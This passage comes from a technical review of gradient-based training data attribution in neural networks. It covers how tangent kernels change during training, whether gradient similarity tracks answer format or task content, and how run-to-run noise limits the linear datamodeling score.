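The pattern was even stronger when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Random passages gave a perplexity of 3.31, the best individual matches 9.93, and the joint match 2.30, close to the 2.01 from training on the real data. In both experiments, individual and joint matching used the same gradients, so individual ranking failed because it ignored how the examples combine. TRAK's inverse matrix makes a similar correction by discounting directions that many training examples share.

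These experiments use more than pretrained gradients. The fine-tuned parameters provide the target direction and, in the classification tasks, the labels. Morris and colleagues also computed gradients at points between the original and the fine-tuned parameters, because gradients may change direction during training.

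## How much the gradient features change during training

The kernel explanation assumes that a network's output gradients stay nearly the same from the random start to the end of training. The pretraining explanation assumes that they stay nearly the same during fine-tuning. The first assumption is wrong for ordinary image classifiers, whose tangent kernel changes a great deal within a few epochs. The effect on attribution is less clear, since a kernel can change while the highest-ranked examples stay mostly the same.

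### How scale and width hold features in place

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, worked out when a network can learn without changing its gradients much. They call this lazy training, and its opposite is feature learning. They compare two effects of a single gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the output gradients. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the gradients change. With a squared loss, this happens when

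$$\kappa = \lVert f_0-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2f\rVert}{\lVert Df\rVert^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. Here $f_0$ is the list of starting outputs, y the list of targets, Df the output gradients and D²f their derivatives. Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies Df and D²f by α too, so the fraction shrinks by a factor of α. If the starting outputs are zero, the distance to the targets stays the same, and κ shrinks as well. A network with a large output scale needs only a tiny movement of its parameters to reach the targets, and its gradients have no room to change.

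One example is a model with one parameter w and output α(w² − 1). It starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and has to reach a target of 1.

| Scale α | κ | Final w | Gradient at the start | Gradient at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.049 | 20 | 20.98 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 200 | 201.00 | 0.5% |

Width has a similar effect, but only with the right scaling. For a network that adds up m hidden units and multiplies the sum by a factor c, Chizat and colleagues show that κ is at most of order

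$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,c}.$$

With $c = 1/\sqrt m$, the factor in the kernel explanation, both terms vanish as the network gets wider. With $c = 1/m$, the second term is 1 at every width, and even an infinitely wide network can learn features. In experiments where networks had to imitate a small network with three hidden units and 100 input values, test error rose with width under the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling and stayed near zero under the $1/m$ scaling.

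Chizat and colleagues tested which regime describes ordinary image classifiers by training VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with its output multiplied by factors from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell as the factor grew, then leveled off. They also widened VGG-11 and a ResNet to seven or eight times the usual number of channels and trained each network twice, once normally and once with a factor large enough to make training effectively linear.

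| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The accuracy gap between the two versions is 28 percentage points for one network and 34 for the other. The gap would be small if normal training stayed close to the linearization, so normal training must have changed the features, even in these wide networks.

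The gap exaggerates how poor the starting features are, though. The linearized networks could not fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues blame on poor conditioning, which makes some patterns extremely slow to learn. They also cite a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4% and a method based on random features that reached 84.2%. Untrained features can therefore contain a lot of useful information about CIFAR-10.

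### The first few epochs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the change directly. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and computed its tangent kernel at many points along the way. To compare two kernels K and K', they used the kernel distance

$$1-\frac{\langle K,K'\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert},$$

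where $\langle K,K'\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. This is one minus the cosine similarity of the two tables of numbers. It is zero if the kernels differ only in overall scale, which is convenient here because the LDS ignores scale too.

The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate until training ended. Training schedules usually reduce the learning rate partway through, which could by itself slow this change, but the pattern was the same with a constant learning rate.

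Fort and colleagues then tested how useful the kernel was at each stage. They trained a network normally up to some epoch, linearized it there, and then trained only the linearized version. Linearizing at epoch 0 uses the random starting kernel, the one behind attribution scores from an untrained network. The kernel began to improve within the first epoch, and after three or four epochs of normal training it gave at most a third of the starting kernel's error. Kernels from between epochs 30 and 90 essentially matched a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

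Large steps were only part of the reason normal training beat the linearized version. Fort and colleagues also continued normal training from each of these points with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original. Normal training still did better, but only if they switched within the first few epochs. A linear approximation therefore works much better around a slightly trained network than around a random one. This supports Park and colleagues' design of TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), which uses the "after kernel", the kernel from the end of training.

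### Alignment while the loss is still high

A network can also learn most of its features before its predictions improve. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. They measure how well a kernel K matches the labels y with

$$A = \frac{y^{\top}Ky}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert^2},$$

which is high when examples with similar labels have high kernel values.

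Their theory starts with a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = a·Wx, and a target sβ·x, where β is a direction of length 1 and s sets the strength of the signal. The starting weights are very small, of size σ. The inputs are whitened, meaning that someone has transformed them to vary equally in all directions. At the start, the kernel of a wide network is proportional to x·x'. The first layer then grows along β, the direction that the one-step theorems also identify, and the kernel becomes proportional to

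$$x\cdot x' + (\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x').$$

The outputs are still tiny at this point because they are products of small weights, so the loss has barely moved. From then on, the kernel grows but keeps its shape. Alignment takes about 1/s, while the loss starts to fall at about log(s/σ²)/s, which is about nine times as long when s = 1 and σ = 0.01.

Networks with ReLU units behaved similarly. Atanasov and colleagues trained one on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The alignment leveled off at around t = 50, but the loss didn't start to change until around t = 300. Kernel regression with the final kernel described the trained network's predictions well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. They also saw signs of the same effect in a wide residual network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

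Without whitening, some directions in ordinary images vary much more than others, and the network learns them at different times. The alignment therefore keeps changing while the loss falls, and the final kernel describes the network less accurately than it does with whitened data, though still much better than the starting kernel. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a study of networks that fit their training data long before they do well on new data, found that alignment rose throughout training in some experiments and went up and down in others.

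Silent alignment makes the loss a poor guide to whether the features are ready to use for attribution. In the digit experiment, a network at t = 100 would look untrained by its loss, but its kernel would already have nearly its final shape. Gradients from t = 0 would not yet give a kernel with that shape.

### Transformers and fine-tuning

Transformers show a similar early change in long training runs. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer over 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and looked almost identical from epoch 219 on. The measurement used only ten training points, so it shows when the kernel settled but gives little evidence about how the examples in a large training set would rank.

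Fine-tuning starts with features that already work, so the kernel may change less than in training from scratch. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer stays stable if the network is wide enough. In real models, the kernel can still change. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the kernel of BERT-small, a smaller version of BERT, became more aligned with the labels during fine-tuning on 1,024 examples.

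How much the gradient features change also depends on the type of fine-tuning. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model earns a reward when its answer is verifiably correct. They found that a linearization around the original model often described the trained model well. In the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the kernel on 256 samples barely changed during reinforcement learning but changed much more during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The attribution experiments with GPT-2 and the instruction-selection methods all used supervised fine-tuning, the less favorable case for treating the kernel as fixed.

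The kernel can change even when each parameter barely moves. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) justify a kernel analysis of Llama-3-8B by noting that its weights moved by less than 0.011 on average in every part of the model. But with 8 billion parameters, many small movements can add up to a large change in the gradients. They also measured the kernel changing early in fine-tuning, by an amount that depended on the task. Similarly, in the RoBERTa experiments, fine-tuning was much closer to linear on film reviews than on some entailment tasks.

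### Attribution scores from different epochs

Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores for CIFAR-10 from networks at different stages of training. They used 100 networks at each stage and compressed each gradient to 1,000 numbers. The last column compares each LDS with the one after 25 epochs.

| Epochs of training | LDS | Share of the LDS after 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
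| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

The LDS reaches about a third of its final value after one epoch of training and most of it after ten. Random differences between networks probably don't explain the low early values, because averaging over 100 networks removes most of those differences. The networks share the remaining error.

The table has no row for zero epochs. The LDS at that point is probably below 0.100, since the kernel already improves during the first epoch. Zhang and colleagues' results for untrained networks can't supply the missing value, because they used images from only two classes and a tenth as many training examples.

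More training does not always help. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, applied TRAK to networks that generate images by gradually removing noise. The best checkpoint for attribution was not the last one. At first sight, this suggests that the features got worse, but another of their results points to the residuals. A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise ε that someone has added to an image. If $\hat\varepsilon$ is its prediction and J the matrix of its output gradients, then

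$$\nabla\lVert\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\rVert^2 = -2J^{\top}(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon), \qquad \nabla\lVert\hat\varepsilon\rVert^2 = 2J^{\top}\hat\varepsilon.$$

TRAK used the first gradient, which comes from the training loss. Zheng and colleagues also tried the second, which ignores the true noise, in a variant called D-TRAK. They had no theoretical reason to expect it to work. With gradients averaged over 1,000 noise levels, D-TRAK reached an LDS of 0.324 on images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and TRAK reached 0.224. With 10 noise levels, D-TRAK scored 0.248 and TRAK scored 0.107.

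D-TRAK was also insensitive to the choice of checkpoint. Both methods use the same J at a given checkpoint, so if the features had deteriorated late in training, D-TRAK should have become less accurate too. A more likely cause of TRAK's decline is that the residual $\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon$ becomes small and mostly random as the model improves. In a classifier, TRAK's output function cancels this shrinkage, but the diffusion version used the loss itself as the output.

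The influence the scores are meant to predict can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that one example's influence on another can peak and even change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. They showed this in a small model that learns a hierarchy of categories and in language models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined 18 versions of Pythia with 154 checkpoints each. Early in training, literature moved the models most toward their final parameters, while text on science and mathematics became more important later. These changes limit how well any score from a single checkpoint can predict influence, but they don't by themselves refute a fixed kernel, since residuals also change during training.

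### Can a changed kernel keep the original ranking?

Supporters of the kernel explanation can accept all these measurements and still reply that a kernel may change a great deal without reordering the examples. The linear networks that Atanasov and colleagues analyzed show that this is possible. With L layers, the final kernel is proportional to

$$x\cdot x' + (L-1)(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x').$$

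The starting kernel is proportional to x·x'. For whitened inputs with 100 values each, we can calculate how much the alignment rises and how similar the final kernel remains to the starting one.

| Layers | Alignment at the start | Alignment at the end | Cosine similarity of the two kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With two layers, the alignment doubles but the kernel values stay almost the same, so plain dot products would give nearly the same ranking before and after training. TRAK's regression weights can be even more stable. If there are more training examples than features, multiplying the features by any invertible matrix leaves the weights unchanged, because the inverse matrix in the formula undoes the multiplication. Training a linear network multiplies its features by such a matrix, so without the random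 compression, its TRAK weights would be the same before and after training, whatever its depth.

Real networks have far more gradient features than training examples, so this cancellation is not exact. A network can also stop responding to parts of the input. In the task that depends on two of 100 values, agreement on those two correlates only 0.14 with agreement on all 100, so a network that has learned the rule would keep little of the original ranking.

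The LDS figures for CIFAR-10 give a rough estimate of where an ordinary network falls between these cases. If early scores predict the retrained networks only through what they share with the final scores, the ratio of the two LDS values roughly equals the correlation between the two sets of scores. That correlation would be 0.32 after one epoch and 0.86 after ten. On this estimate, the final ranking keeps a recognizable part of the early one, but not most of it.

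Even so, changing features may not be the main reason for the difference, because TRAK's residual factor is also inaccurate when computed from an early network. Suppose one training image in ten has a large final residual, the other residuals are zero, and the regression weights average zero and are unrelated to the residuals. Scores that leave out the residual factor would then have a correlation of 0.32 with the full scores. If the residuals were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation would be 0.87. After one epoch, the residuals are already somewhat informative, so their inaccuracy probably lowers the correlation less than in the first case. But the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from inaccurate residuals and how much from changing features.

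The complexity gap from *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* only partly supports the reply. It agrees moderately with scores from trained networks but doesn't measure influence on a particular test example. Because the kernel changes fastest on the highest-scoring examples, the starting kernel may also be least reliable for the unusual examples that matter most.

Because TRAK averages the regression weights and the residual factors separately, one could combine weights from the random starting parameters with residuals from the end of training, then do the reverse, and compute the LDS of each combination. If the change in the features hardly mattered, the first combination would score close to 0.308. If it stayed near the score of a fully untrained network, the change in the features would account for most of the improvement.

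## Whether gradient agreement reflects task content or surface form

Gradient scores could rank training examples better than chance by reflecting surface form rather than task content. Two math problems may have similar gradients because both require multiplication, or because both have a single letter as their answer. These two causes are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, since questions that test the same kind of knowledge often have the same format. Kim, Jung and colleagues separated them in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by putting the same questions into different answer formats. In the language models they tested, gradient agreement depended on whether the formats matched rather than whether the questions did.

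### Five benchmarks in seven formats

Kim and colleagues used five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, SQuAD reading comprehension, GSM8K school math and ARC-Challenge science, while CRUXEval asks what a piece of code will output. They rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats, which they grouped into three classes:

- **Binary:** True/False and Yes/No
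- **Four options:** A–D, a–d, W–Z and 1–4
- **Structured:** JSON, a text format for data that programs can read

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and compressed each one to 16,384 numbers. They used gradients only from the body of the transformer, leaving out the tables that convert words to vectors at the input and vectors to word probabilities at the output. This removes the most direct effect of shared vocabulary, but some effect remains because backpropagation carries the residual for the answer words into the body.

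They then averaged the cosine similarity over all 4,096 pairs of examples from two datasets. These raw averages aren't comparable, because some datasets have noisier gradients than others. To correct for this, they divided by how similar the gradients are within each dataset:

$$\text{corrected similarity} = \frac{\text{average similarity between A and B}}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}},$$

where $c_A$ is the average similarity of two different examples from A, and $c_B$ the same for B. The formula assumes that each gradient, scaled to length 1, is a direction common to its whole dataset plus unrelated noise. Suppose that $c_A$ is 0.25 and $c_B$ is 0.16. The common direction then contributes a length of √0.25 = 0.5 to each gradient in A and √0.16 = 0.4 to each gradient in B. Even if both datasets had exactly the same common direction, their examples would have an average similarity of only 0.5 × 0.4 =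 0.2. If the measured average is 0.08, the corrected similarity is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

| What the two datasets share | Number of pairs | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Format class, but not benchmark | 210 | About 0.4 |
| Benchmark, but not format class | 70 | About 0 |
| Neither | 280 | −0.001 on average, at most 0.03 |

The pattern was the same in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at every stage of training that Kim and colleagues tested, including ten checkpoints each of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models. The OLMo checkpoints ranged from 1 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, so even the earliest was not a random initialization. A random network could behave differently, because tangent kernels change fastest at the start of training and language models take only their first few steps to learn which words occur together.

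### Why early gradients reflect the format

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, had already found a format effect in a single dataset. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on an entailment task with the answers "True" and "False". They compared the gradient on the real data with the gradient on the same inputs with shuffled answers. Shuffling keeps the format but breaks the link between input and answer. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was close to 1 before fine-tuning and about 0.2 after 400 steps.

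The residuals may explain the effect of shuffling the answers. If the model initially gives both words almost no probability, each example mainly raises the probability of its own answer. In a batch with equal numbers of each answer, the average residual is −0.5 for "True" and −0.5 for "False", and shuffling doesn't change that. Once the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, a "True" example has residuals of −0.5 and +0.5, and a "False" example has the reverse. These residuals average to zero, so the remaining gradient depends on which inputs go with which answer, and shuffling destroys that pairing.

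An untrained language model gives both words almost no probability, so the format should account for most of its average gradient too. This may be partly why LESS benefits from its warm-up, since a model that has already learned the common formats has more to learn from the content than from the format.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found a similar effect with generated training data. The paper compared question–answer pairs and longer documents based on two unrelated collections of texts. Gradient similarity was at least 0.94 between question–answer pairs from different collections, but at most 0.26 between question–answer pairs and documents, even when they came from the same collection.

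### What the format experiment can't detect

Content still has an effect in Kim and colleagues' results. Their correction gives every dataset a similarity of 1 with itself. Changing the benchmark while keeping the format lowers this to about 0.4, which is a large difference.

Their measure also barely detects agreement about individual questions. If two datasets contain the same 64 questions in different formats, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs match a question with itself. Suppose those pairs had a similarity of 0.3 and all the others had a similarity of zero. The average would be 0.3/64, or about 0.0047, and dividing by 0.2 as in the example above would give 0.023. Kim and colleagues treat anything within 0.02 of zero as no similarity, so this much agreement would barely exceed their cutoff. Attribution methods rank individual examples, so they may be able to use agreement that this correction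 treats as noise.

Gradient agreement that is not due to format is not simply due to shared meaning either. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts using Llama-2-7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings, vectors meant to represent meaning, poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients.

### The formats that LESS selects

Kim and colleagues also examined the training data that Xia, Malladi and colleagues selected with LESS and published. LESS chose 13,533 examples from a pool of 270,679 for each of three target benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), BBH (reasoning problems) and TyDiQA (questions in nine languages about short passages). The pool contained no data from these benchmarks. A format's share of the selection is approximately its share of the pool multiplied by the factor by which it was over-represented.

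| Target | Answer format of the target | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Approximate share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Single letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

The figure for MMLU is the most striking, but letter answers still made up only about 3% of the examples selected for it. The share of long free-form answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. LESS therefore mostly selected against long answers, and its preference for letter answers was a small part of the overall change.

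This analysis separates format from content less cleanly than the experiment with rewritten questions, because multiple-choice examples in the pool probably resemble MMLU in subject as well as format. The labels also come from simple rules, which agreed with human labels on 27 of 30 examples. When Kim and colleagues used a broader definition of written-out reasoning, its over-representation for BBH fell from 2.4 times to 1.7 times.

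### Can word matching do as well?

If gradients mostly capture surface form, a method that only compares words might do just as well. The usual choice is BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Xia, Malladi and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-7B. Data selected by BM25 gave an average score of 46.7 on the three benchmarks, about the same as gradients without the warm-up (46.2) but lower than the full method (49.3).

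In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with gradients on a different task. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model 5,415 prompts about facts, such as which country a college is in, and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the source of each fact. Their gradient method, TrackStar, combines ideas from TracIn and TRAK.

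They judged the methods by mean reciprocal rank, which measures how well a method finds sentences that state the fact. It is 1 if such a sentence always comes first and 0.5 if the first such sentence always comes second. They also measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed after one training step on a retrieved sentence, averaged over the top ten sentences.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability |
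|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Plain gradient dot products | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| TrackStar without its correction for the prompt template | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% |

BM25 was much better at finding sentences that stated the fact, but the sentences TrackStar chose changed the prediction more than twice as much as BM25's did. They even had more effect than sentences known to state the fact. Part of this advantage is built in, since gradient dot products predict, to first order, the effect of a single training step. The experiment doesn't show which sentences would matter most if they were removed and the model was retrained.

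Without a correction for the template, many top-ranked sentences mostly imitated the wording of the prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore reduced the weight of about 1,000 gradient directions, out of 65,000, that the prompts had in common. This improved the search for facts by almost a quarter but barely changed the effect on predictions.

Kim and colleagues measured plain cosine similarity, as LESS does, which doesn't correct for directions that many training examples share. TRAK and influence functions reduce the weight of those directions, so the format may affect them less, although this depends on how common the format is in the training data. TRAK was the best method on untrained image classifiers, but in its original form it failed almost completely in the Wikipedia search, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.001.

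### Random selection from large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested LESS on two much larger collections of instructions and conversations, one with over a million examples and the other with over 440,000. They selected 10,000 examples with each method, fine-tuned two models on them, and compared the results with five random selections.

| Model and data | LESS | Random, average | Random, worst of five |
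|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 55.5 | 58.1 | 57.0 |
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 50.8 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 53.8 | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 53.5 | 53.4 | 52.8 |

LESS was worse than the worst random selection in three of the four cases. However, it needs examples of the task it should improve, and Xia, Yu and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool instead of examples from the benchmarks. LESS therefore selected for similarity to the pool itself, so its failure doesn't show that gradients lack information about tasks.

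LESS does better when it has examples of the target tasks. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tasks. LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 40.9 for random selection and 42.2 for random selection with equal numbers of examples from each source. RDS+, which compares activations and requires much less compute, averaged 46.4.

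The comparison also depends on whether success is measured by loss or by task score. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, sorted a pool of training examples into ten groups by similarity to the target examples and trained a model on 500 examples from each. Greater similarity reliably led to lower loss on the target only when it was measured with gradients. But on four of five tasks, the group closest by text embeddings gave better task scores than the group closest by gradients, despite its higher loss. The format effect could explain this, because learning to phrase answers in the expected way lowers the loss even if the model doesn't get more answers right.

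### Evidence that gradients follow content

Xia, Malladi and colleagues claim that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that require the same kind of reasoning as the target task. Their example is a Bengali question about a short passage. BM25 and a method based on activations both selected Bengali texts for other tasks, such as filling in missing words and detecting hate speech. LESS selected an English question about a passage, so in this case the gradients clearly matched something other than language or vocabulary. But the English example also had the same format as the target, so we can't tell whether LESS matched the reasoning or the kind of answer.

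*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 math questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

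A document that influenced one math question often had a similar influence on others that required the same procedure with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the math questions. The influential documents for math often explained the procedure instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a document showing how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation. Code that computes a slope looks different from an answer written in sentences, so a shared format is unlikely to explain these matches.

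Ruis and colleagues also repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar to the math problems but required no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared. They still attribute some of the original correlation to how the models laid out their reasoning steps. Separately, they found that removing the fine-tuning documents with the highest influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing those with the most similar gradients. The inverse Hessian seems to matter, so these results don't carry over directly to plain gradient similarity. The results also come from fully trained models, which have learned procedures that an untrained network can't represent.

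Gradients can also distinguish tasks when the format is constant. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) used Tox21, a set of 12 tasks in which a model predicts whether a molecule is active in a particular toxicity test. Gradient similarity between tasks correlated at 0.65 with how closely the tasks were related in practice. All 12 tasks have yes-or-no labels, so differences in answer format can't explain the correlation. But related toxicity tests often give the same result for a molecule, and this agreement between labels could produce some of the correlation.

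### When format is a real influence

If a training example's format changes a prediction, a score that reflects the format is correct, even if the score is a poor guide to which examples cover the same subject. Wang, Si and colleagues found that after 300 steps of fine-tuning on the entailment task, mT5 answered "True" or "False" to 90% of the questions in TriviaQA. The entailment examples contained no useful trivia but strongly influenced the answers.

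The format can also change what a model learns from the same facts. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021) converted three multiple-choice datasets into open questions by removing the options. Models improved with more training examples on the multiple-choice versions, but performance on the open questions improved almost only with larger models.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improves benchmark results, but they dispute that similar gradients mean similar skills. The distinction between format and skill matters most to someone who wants to trace a statement to its source or teach a model a new skill. Someone who only wants to predict the results of retraining can use a score based on format, as long as format has the same effect in the retrained models.

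### A controlled test for an untrained network

Differences in answer format cannot explain the LDS results for random networks, because the format never varied in those experiments. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used image classifiers, and every example in a dataset had the same set of possible labels. For images, the corresponding shallow explanation is that the scores reflect matching labels and similar pixels.

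Repeating the comparison of 35 datasets on language models with random parameters would test the role of format directly. Pythia's developers have published the parameters from before the first training step, but the test should use several random starts. An untrained model gives every word about the same tiny probability, so residuals match only when two answers contain the same word. The second explanation therefore predicts similar gradients for two A–D datasets, where a quarter of the pairs have the same answer letter, but not for an A–D dataset and a W–Z dataset, which have no answers in common. These two formats do have similar gradients in trained models, so if their gradients differ in untrained ones, that would show that models learn to treat option labels alike.

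Similar gradients alone wouldn't show that the scores predict influence, so the test also needs retrained models and tasks simple enough for a small transformer to learn from scratch, such as adding two numbers or finding the largest in a list. Each task could have answers in two formats, such as a number or an option letter, with 500 examples of each combination of task and format. Random halves of these 2,000 examples would contain different numbers of letter answers, so a score that depended only on format could get an LDS above zero, like one based only on the numbers of cats and dogs. If every subset instead contained exactly 500 examples in each format, that score would have the same sum for every subset, and an LDS above zero would have to come from something else. Keeping the number of examples per task equal as well would rule out scores that depend only on the task.

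Shared words could still produce a positive result. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, addresses this by paraphrasing facts so that the training examples and test questions share fewer words. *Select or Project?* (2026) checks whether a paraphrased example's gradient is closer to the original's gradient than to those of other examples. An untrained network would probably do badly on such a test when the paraphrase shares few words with the original, because it hasn't learned which words have similar meanings.

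## Whether the scores describe one trained model or the average of many

Because training is noisy, an example's influence can differ from one run to the next. Suppose four runs on the same data all give q an output of 1. Without training example p, runs from the same four starting points give outputs of 3, −1, 3 and −1. Removing p raises the output by 2 in two runs and lowers it by 2 in the other two, so its average influence is zero. Explaining why one particular model gave an answer requires the change in that run, but someone choosing data for a future run can only use the average.

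An untrained network's gradients contain no information about the order in which a later training run will use the examples. Averaging over 100 random networks also removes most of what is specific to any one initialization. The scores can therefore at best estimate average influence across many trained models, which is what the LDS tests.

### What the LDS measures

*MAGIC* splits the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(S)$ for a random subset S of the training data into two parts:

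$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(S)-f(S))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(S)-\mathbb{E}[f(S)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}[f(S)].$$

Here f(S) is the output of a network trained on S, and the averages run over starting parameters and batch orders. Better scores can reduce only the first part, because the second comes from differences between networks trained on the same data.

Zhang and colleagues note that an LDS measures how well scores fit a network design and a training procedure, not how well they fit one trained model. They warn that it may misjudge methods such as TracIn, which describe a single run. This limit also makes their result less surprising. The trained networks that normally provide TRAK's scores aren't the ones retrained for the LDS test, so anything peculiar to them is noise in the test, and an untrained network doesn't score worse for lacking it.

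*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (November 2026) measured this noise using 12,000 retrained ResNet-9 networks and 8,000 retrained copies each of BERT and GPT-2. For each test example, it divided the variance from training randomness by the variance from the choice of subset. If λ is this ratio and we average R retrained networks per subset, the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. The last three columns of the table follow from the median ratios.

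| Network and data | Noise-to-signal ratio λ | Share of variance from training randomness | Highest possible correlation, one network per subset | Highest possible correlation, five networks per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 77% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 28% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For ResNet-9, the random starting parameters and batch order affect a typical output more than which half of the data the network is trained on. BERT and GPT-2 vary less between runs, probably because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters. The difference between one run and the average therefore matters most for networks trained from scratch, and the finding about random parameters also applies to those networks.

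Zhang and colleagues retrained one network on each of their 50 subsets. If their cat and dog classifiers were as noisy as the ones in the table, TRAK's LDS of 0.324 on trained networks would correspond to a correlation of about 0.68 with the average output. Their task is smaller and has only two classes, so the true figure could be quite different. But a low LDS doesn't necessarily mean the scores are bad.

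Averaging 20 networks per subset would still leave the ResNet-9 figure about 8% too low. The November 2026 paper therefore trains at least two networks per subset, estimates the noise from the differences between them, and subtracts it. This gives a better estimate of how well the scores predict average outputs, but not of how well they describe any one network.

The same paper computed influence functions from ten fine-tuned GPT-2 models with EK-FAC, an efficient approximation of the inverse Hessian, and got an LDS of 0.464 with five networks per subset. With one network per subset, that would be about 0.41. On the same passages, the TRAK scores of Zhang and colleagues reached only 0.18 before fine-tuning and 0.16 after. So pretrained gradients matched fine-tuned ones only under a method that used both poorly. It is not known whether they would still match with EK-FAC.

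### How much influence two runs share

Removing half of the training data has a much larger effect than removing one example. If 5,000 examples have independent effects of about equal size, the total effect of a random half varies by about 35 times the effect of a single example. So an LDS can be clearly above zero even when no single example's influence is detectable.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured the influence of single examples directly by retraining without each one. They used small convolutional networks trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, or As from Bs in a similar collection of letters. Each retraining began from the same random start, and they repeated the whole procedure from other starts. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores from two different starts.

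| Score | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual leave-one-out influence | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 0.004 |
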